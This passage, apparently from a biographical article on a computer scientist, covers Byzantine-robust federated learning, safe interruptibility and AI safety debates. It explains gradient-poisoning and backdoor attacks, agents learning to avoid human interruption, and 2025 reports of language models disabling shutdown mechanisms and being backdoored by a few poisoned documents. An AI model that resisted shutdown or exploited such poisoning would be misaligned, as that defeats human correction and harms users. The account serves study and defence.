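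Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) soon defeated Bulyan in *A Little Is Enough* by taking the opposite approach and changing every parameter a little. Suppose 24 of 50 workers are corrupt and all send the same value for some parameter. The attackers need two more workers for a majority, so they choose a value that about two honest workers are likely to exceed. In a normal distribution, 4% of values lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and 4% of 50 is two. The attackers therefore send the mean plus 1.75 standard deviations, and their value is likely to become the median. They can estimate the mean and the spread from their own data, without seeing anyone else's.

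Krum is vulnerable to even smaller shifts. Two honest gradients, each with its own random error of about σ per parameter, typically differ by √2 · σ per parameter. A false gradient exactly σ above the mean in every parameter is equally far from the honest ones. If the attackers use a smaller shift, the false gradient is closer to the honest gradients than they are to each other, so Krum tends to select it.

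Baruch and colleagues tested a shift of one standard deviation on CIFAR-10, with 20% of the workers corrupt. Without an attack, their model reached 59.6% accuracy. In relative terms, the attack reduced this by 66% with Krum, 52% with Bulyan and 45% with a trimmed mean, which drops extreme values of each parameter. Plain averaging lost only 28%, because the honest majority diluted the shift, but a single attacker can still ruin the average with a cruder attack.

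The same method can plant a backdoor. In one experiment, the attackers trained the model to read any digit with a bright square in the corner as a zero. With Krum as the defence, the backdoor worked on every test image with the square, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 96.1% to 95.2%. An engineer who checked only overall accuracy would probably not notice the backdoor.

### Momentum

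These attacks hide in the differences between honest gradients, so one defence is to make the differences smaller. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, had each worker send its momentum, a running average of its gradients:

mₜ = β · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · gₜ.

With β = 0.9, a worker keeps nine tenths of its previous momentum and adds one tenth of its new gradient. If random errors are independent from step to step, they partly cancel and settle at about 23% of their original size. This brings the honest workers' messages closer together, so an attacker who wants to stay among them can deviate less from them. However, the momentum contains gradients from earlier versions of the model, so it lags behind the true gradient.

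The group wrote that the field "arguably rests on fragile foundations". Several earlier proofs, including those for Krum and Bulyan, had assumed that the noise in honest gradients vanishes, which is often false in practice. The new proof needs only standard assumptions about SGD and holds as long as fewer than half of the machines are attackers.

The server still needs a robust aggregation rule. The proof requires the rule's output to stay within λ times the largest distance between two honest inputs from the honest average. If f of the n workers are attackers, no rule can guarantee a λ below f/(n − f), which is 0.4 when two of seven workers are attackers. In that case, a variant of Krum achieves about 2.3. Averaging the most tightly clustered group of n − f gradients achieves 0.8, but finding that group can take too long. El Mhamdi and his co-authors had calculated that if 27 of 57 workers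 were attackers, a server checking a billion groups per second would need more than five months for one update.

Farhadkhani and colleagues tested four attacks on three image datasets. Momentum and robust aggregation worked best together, and either one alone did poorly against some attacks.

### When honest workers disagree

Momentum reduces random errors, but it can't remove lasting differences between the workers' data. Hospitals that train a model together have different patients, so their honest gradients will differ no matter how long each hospital averages its own. The 2022 proof avoids this difficulty by assuming that all honest workers draw their data from the same distribution.

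With heterogeneous data, some error is unavoidable. Suppose seven cooks send corrections to head office, and two of them may have been bribed. Five ask for no change and two ask for one more gram of salt. If those two were bribed, the honest cooks all want no change, and head office should answer 0. But if those two are honest cooks whose guests like salty food, and two of the other five were bribed, the honest average is 0.4 grams. Head office receives the same seven numbers in both cases, so it can't be right in both.

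Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, a paper whose authors include Guerraoui's former student El Mhamdi, measure this kind of error with a coefficient κ*. It is the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest gradients, in the worst case. If head office answers 0 and the honest average is 0.4, the squared error is 0.16 and the variance is 0.24, which gives 2/3. In general, every rule satisfies

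κ* ≥ f / (n − 2f).

The bound grows without limit as the share of attackers approaches one half. The coefficient refines a criterion that Guerraoui's group introduced in 2023. In training, the guaranteed loss in the final model's quality grows in proportion to the coefficient. Better aggregation can reduce the error only as far as this bound, and reducing it further requires fewer attackers or more similar data.

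### The book and recent results

Guerraoui, Gupta and Pinot's 2024 book, subtitled *Distributed Methods for Safe AI*, has a chapter on the fundamentals that *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) cites. In 2025 Guerraoui and five colleagues released ByzFL, a research framework for robust federated learning. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) cites ByzFL.

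Federated learning keeps the data on the workers' machines, but a curious server can still infer private information from their gradients. Workers can prevent this by adding random noise, but that makes honest gradients harder to tell from false ones. In *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025) reduced this conflict with an algorithm called CafCor. Each pair of workers secretly agrees on random numbers in advance. One worker adds them to its gradient and the other subtracts them, so the numbers hide the individual gradients but cancel in the sum. Each worker also adds some independent noise.

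Krum would undo this cancellation, because it keeps one gradient with all its noise. CafCor's server therefore finds the direction in which the gradients vary most and reduces the weight of those that lie far out in that direction. It repeats this several times and uses the weighted average with the smallest maximum variance. Allouah and colleagues proved that when few workers are malicious, the model is nearly as good as if the workers could trust the server with their data. This holds even if the malicious workers reveal their shared secrets to the server, but the server must follow the protocol. The experiments used MNIST and the similar Fashion-MNIST, which are small datasets by the standards of 2025.

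Bareilles and colleagues give the best guarantees for Krum and Multi-Krum as of February 2026. With 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, no rule can have a coefficient κ* below 0.125. Their formulas put Krum's κ* between about 1.2 and 6.6, and Multi-Krum's, with m = 90, between 0.5 and 2.6. They call theirs the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, although the AggregaThor report had already claimed one in 2019 for an older and weaker criterion. Multi-Krum's exact κ* is still unknown, but when fewer than a third of the workers are Byzantine, its lower bound is four times the minimum for any rule, so Multi-Krum can't be the best possible rule in that range.

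## Human interruption of learning agents and his statements on AI safety

In 2017, the year it introduced Krum, Guerraoui's group also studied how to keep a machine from learning to avoid human intervention. The problem comes up in reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually settles on the actions that earn the most. Stopping the agent also cuts off its rewards, so it may learn to avoid situations in which people stop it.

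### One robot and a stop button

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper from Google DeepMind and Oxford, Orseau and Armstrong gave the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting a box indoors and 1 point for fetching one from outside, so it should go outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person switches the robot off and carries it in. A trip outside therefore earns only 0.5 points on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. Its owner, who wanted to keep it dry, has accidentally taught it to undervalue the boxes outside.

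Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during training, it ends up behaving in the way that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether an agent has this property can depend on a small detail of how it learns. Q-learning and SARSA, two standard methods, both keep a table with a value Q for every action in every state. Suppose an action earns the reward r and leads to a new state s′. Q-learning then moves the value of that action towards

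r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over all actions a′ available in the new state, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. SARSA uses the value of the action that the agent actually takes next instead of the maximum.

Outside the warehouse, fetching a box is worth 1 and being switched off is worth 0. Ignoring discounting, Q-learning always assigns going outside a value of 1, because fetching the box is still the best available action even when a person prevents it. SARSA assigns going outside a value of 1 on dry days and 0 on wet days, when a person switches the robot off. The average is 0.5, so the SARSA robot stays inside and sorts boxes. Orseau and Armstrong fixed SARSA by making it use the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption.

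Awkwardly, their method requires the agent to ignore the stop button sometimes, because an agent that people interrupt at every opportunity never learns what rewards it could have received. The probability that it ignores the button shrinks towards zero as training continues.

### Adam's and Bob's cars

In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), El Mhamdi, Guerraoui, Hadrien Hendrikx and Alexandre Maurer studied what happens when several agents learn side by side.

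In their example, Adam and Bob ride in self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Bob behind Adam. The cars earn rewards for arriving quickly and incur a small penalty for driving too close to the car in front. Left alone, they learn to drive fast and keep a safe distance. But Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is right behind him, because he is afraid of a collision. Bob's car therefore does better by following too closely, since the penalty is smaller than the reward it would lose to delays. One day there is snow on the road and Adam needs to brake, but he doesn't dare because Bob's car is too close.

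Nobody has ever interrupted Bob's car, but it learned from the interruptions of Adam's, so giving each car an algorithm that is safe for a single agent would not solve the problem. The single-agent definition doesn't fit either, because the best behaviour for one car depends on what the other does, and while both keep learning there may be no fixed best behaviour to compare them with.

El Mhamdi and his co-authors defined "dynamic" safe interruptibility in terms of the learning process. However people interrupt, the agents must try every action in every state infinitely often. Given the agents' current values, the state and the action, the probability of each possible update must also not depend on how often people interrupt. A single Q-learning agent that explores enough meets this definition. Ordinary SARSA doesn't, because its update depends on the next action, which a person may have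 forced.

### What each agent can see

With several agents, the result depends on whether they can see each other's actions. If they can, Q-learning still works, because each agent records a value for every combination of actions, and whether a person forced one of those actions doesn't affect the combination's outcome. The drawback is the size of the table, which needs almost ten million entries per state for ten agents with five actions each, compared with five for an agent that records only its own actions.

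When agents see only their own actions, interruptions can change what they learn, even in a very simple game. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both earn a point if they choose the same number. The second agent currently rates 1 higher but picks at random in 20% of rounds. It therefore plays 0 in 10% of rounds, so the first agent earns a point in one round out of ten when it plays 0. If a person then forces the second agent to play 1 in nine rounds out of ten, the second agent plays 0 in only 1% of rounds, and the first agent earns a point in only one round out of a hundred when it plays 0. The first agent can't tell that a person caused the drop, so it learns to rate 0 lower.

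The solution is to tell every agent, at the end of each step, whether any of them was interrupted. The agents then leave the interrupted steps out of their learning. Bob's car would ignore every step in which Adam took the controls, and would learn from the remaining steps only that driving too close loses points.

Deleting experiences can itself distort learning, as Orseau and Armstrong had warned. A car that forgot every step on which it skidded would learn that it never skids. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that this can't happen in their model, where the decision to interrupt comes before the outcome of a step and doesn't depend on it. If Adam brakes after a skid, the car forgets only the braking step, so it still remembers the skid.

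The guarantee is linked to fault tolerance because it covers every possible pattern of interruptions, including malicious ones. Adam might brake on purpose to teach Bob's car a dangerous habit. The paper calls such a person a Byzantine operator, since the human in charge is the part of the system that may behave arbitrarily. The guarantee protects only what the agents learn, so a malicious operator can still crash the car while he is driving it. The agents also need a truthful signal about who was interrupted, whereas Krum's server has no such signal and must evaluate the gradients themselves.

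### Limits of the result and the 2017 publicity

The theorems assume a finite number of states that the agents observe completely, and real traffic meets neither condition. They also require a lot of exploration. In one of the paper's schedules, the share of random actions after t steps is c / log t, where c is at most 1, and the share of stop commands that an agent ignores follows a similar formula. With both constants at 1, an agent still acts at random about 7% of the time after a million steps and ignores about 7% of stop commands. Halving these figures takes a trillion steps. Smaller constants make the agent ignore fewer commands but slow its learning. Guerraoui and his co-authors designed the schedules for an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and expected schedules that decrease faster to work in practice.

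The authors concede that interruptions can still favour one equilibrium over another, because they push agents into some situations more often than others. In the matching game, "both play 0" and "both play 1" are equally good, and interruptions could tip the agents towards either. The paper contains no experiments and leaves neural networks, which most modern systems use instead of tables, to future work.

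EPFL's news release, *How can humans keep the upper hand on artificial intelligence?*, was much less restrained. In it, Maurer said that the method works however complicated the AI system is, and would work even with the Terminator. Guerraoui said that AI "will always seek to avoid human intervention". That is wrong even for simple agents, since a lone Q-learning agent that explores enough doesn't learn to avoid interruptions. Elsewhere in the release he described the problem more accurately, saying that stopping the robot is easy and the challenge is to keep the interruption from changing what it learns. El Mhamdi, more cautious, said that the self-driving shuttle buses in the Swiss town of Sion couldn't safely use such learning without human supervision. According to EPFL's *LPD in the News*, the newspaper *Le Temps* asked in its headline whether AI was already out of control.

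In tests published in 2025 by Palisade Research, an American AI safety group, several leading language models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when told not to interfere with the mechanism. How often this happened varied with the model and the wording of the instructions, so "always" is still too strong. The 2017 repair might not help here, because a language model can infer from its instructions that a shutdown would leave the task unfinished, even if it has no interruptions to forget. Yudkowsky (2017) explains in *Interruptibility* that interruptibility is only one part of corrigibility, the wider goal of building advanced agents that let their makers correct mistakes.

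### AI for a general audience

Guerraoui's popular work is calmer. *Turing à la plage* ("Turing at the beach"; Guerraoui and Hoang, 2020) is an introduction to AI built around Alan Turing's writings, although its blurb opens by asking whether algorithms will one day dominate humans. The book covers topics from the first calculating machines to learning algorithms, as well as malicious uses and unintended side effects. Revol (2021) reviewed it for the bulletin of the French computing society and found it clear and well illustrated. Her one mild complaint was that it sometimes stretches results from computer science to everyday life. For example, it quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's remark that if every problem whose solution is easy to check were also easy to solve, anyone who could appreciate a symphony would be Mozart.

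In June 2021 Guerraoui gave a lecture in Rabat on the myths and realities of AI, for the centenary of Switzerland's diplomatic presence in Morocco. In the published text, Guerraoui (2022, *Intelligences artificielles*) defines AI as a machine's ability to solve a problem people thought only humans could solve. By this definition, nothing remains AI for long. Addition counted when Blaise Pascal built his calculator, and chess counted until machines beat the champions and people got used to it. Guerraoui said he didn't much like the term and that its only advantage was filling lecture halls. He called AI merely a feat of computing at a given moment, and preferred to speak of algorithms and machines.

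He gave two reasons why computing had become so powerful: algorithms that learn, and networks of machines. To show what a network can add, he asked how an ordinary player could face the chess champions Karpov and Kasparov at the same time without losing to both. The player puts them in separate rooms and carries each one's moves to the other. The champions are then in effect playing each other, so if the player loses one game, the player wins the other.

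In his account, the same two ingredients, learning algorithms and networks, make computing dangerous. Learning algorithms improve by making mistakes, and he said that designers must always expect another one, which is frightening when the algorithms fly planes or help with heart surgery. Networks lose the universality he had discussed at the Collège de France, and their designers may not notice at once that they have lost control. One of his examples was the Wall Street crash of 2010, when automatic sell orders piled up without buyers and about 862 billion dollars disappeared within minutes. He also noted that Turing had proved in 1936 that algorithms can't solve every problem, however powerful the machine. He thought nobody could say which technology would matter in the future, and advised Morocco to train people who could adapt.

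### The case against large models

The following year he co-authored a much sharper warning. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) argued that such models can't be both highly accurate and secure. A secure model, in this sense, doesn't reveal what individual users wrote, and malicious users can't distort it. Guerraoui was one of eight authors, so the wording can't be taken as his alone.

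All the world's books contain roughly 10¹³ words, by the paper's estimate, while a billion people who each type 300 words a day produce a hundred times as many in a decade. The paper argues that developers who want the most accurate model will therefore use what ordinary people write, which is often private and mostly unverified. Honest users will also complete a sentence such as "the greatest tennis player of all time is" with different names, and this variation makes false data hard to spot.

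The mathematics is the same as for the seven cooks, because nobody can tell an honest user with unusual data from a malicious one. If one user in 1,000 may be malicious and values range from −1 to +1, no method can guarantee an error below about 0.001 per parameter. In a model with 10¹² parameters, that error in each amounts to a distance of 1,000 from the honest average.

Privacy is also harder to protect in large models. The usual standard, differential privacy, requires that removing any one user's data barely changes the result. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a theorem suggesting that a model can meet this standard and remain accurate only if it has far more users than parameters. A model with trillions of parameters would need more users than there are people on Earth.

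They concluded that regulators should presume large models unlawful until their developers prove otherwise, much as regulators already do with new aircraft and medicines. They also called for a moratorium on deploying and selling such models on a large scale.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from averages to language models. Some learning problems amount to computing an average, so no method can be secure for all learning problems. But a developer needs a method for only one kind of model, and that kind may be easier to secure. The paper argues that this is unlikely but doesn't prove it. The distance of 1,000 also sounds worse than it is. If users' values are around 1, an error of 0.001 is a tenth of one per cent, the same as the share of malicious users. The paper also accepts that training can be made secure against poisoning if most users are honest and their data are plentiful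 and similar.

Later experiments support the warning about malicious data, though for a different reason. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At every size tested, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest models had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. So few documents hardly shift an average, so the theorem alone would suggest almost no damage. But honest texts almost never contain the trigger phrase, so they don't outweigh the poisoned examples. The experiment shows that poisoning is easy, but it doesn't establish the 2022 paper's claim that preventing it must make a model much less accurate.

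### Bad data and critical uses

Since then, Guerraoui has mostly talked about data when asked about AI safety. In a November 2023 interview listed by Avis d'experts, a Swiss website, he blamed ChatGPT's occasional nonsense on too little care with the data. His 2025 statement to ACM that robustness is machine learning's most important challenge fits this view. The statement concerns faulty data and machines, and doesn't mention agents that avoid human control, the danger he had stressed in 2017.

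He set out his position most fully in *Trustworthy AI without trusted data*, an EPFL release about the ByzFL software. He and his team said that one can build trustworthy AI without trusting any individual source of data.

This sounds far more hopeful than the 2022 paper. The two are compatible, because Guerraoui assumes that most data are good, and the paper doesn't rule out secure models that are less accurate. But the release doesn't mention any loss of accuracy. He named the conflict in the title of his keynote at the Insomni'hack security conference, *The AI Paradox: Safety vs Performance*.

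Guerraoui told EPFL that a bad film recommendation does no harm, but that cancer diagnosis, cars and aeroplanes are different. For those uses, he said, AI still has to get from "an animal circus" to something people can trust. He feared it might take some big accidents for the public and politicians to understand this. He proposed a certification system, which he thought Switzerland could offer because of its reputation for building things that work.
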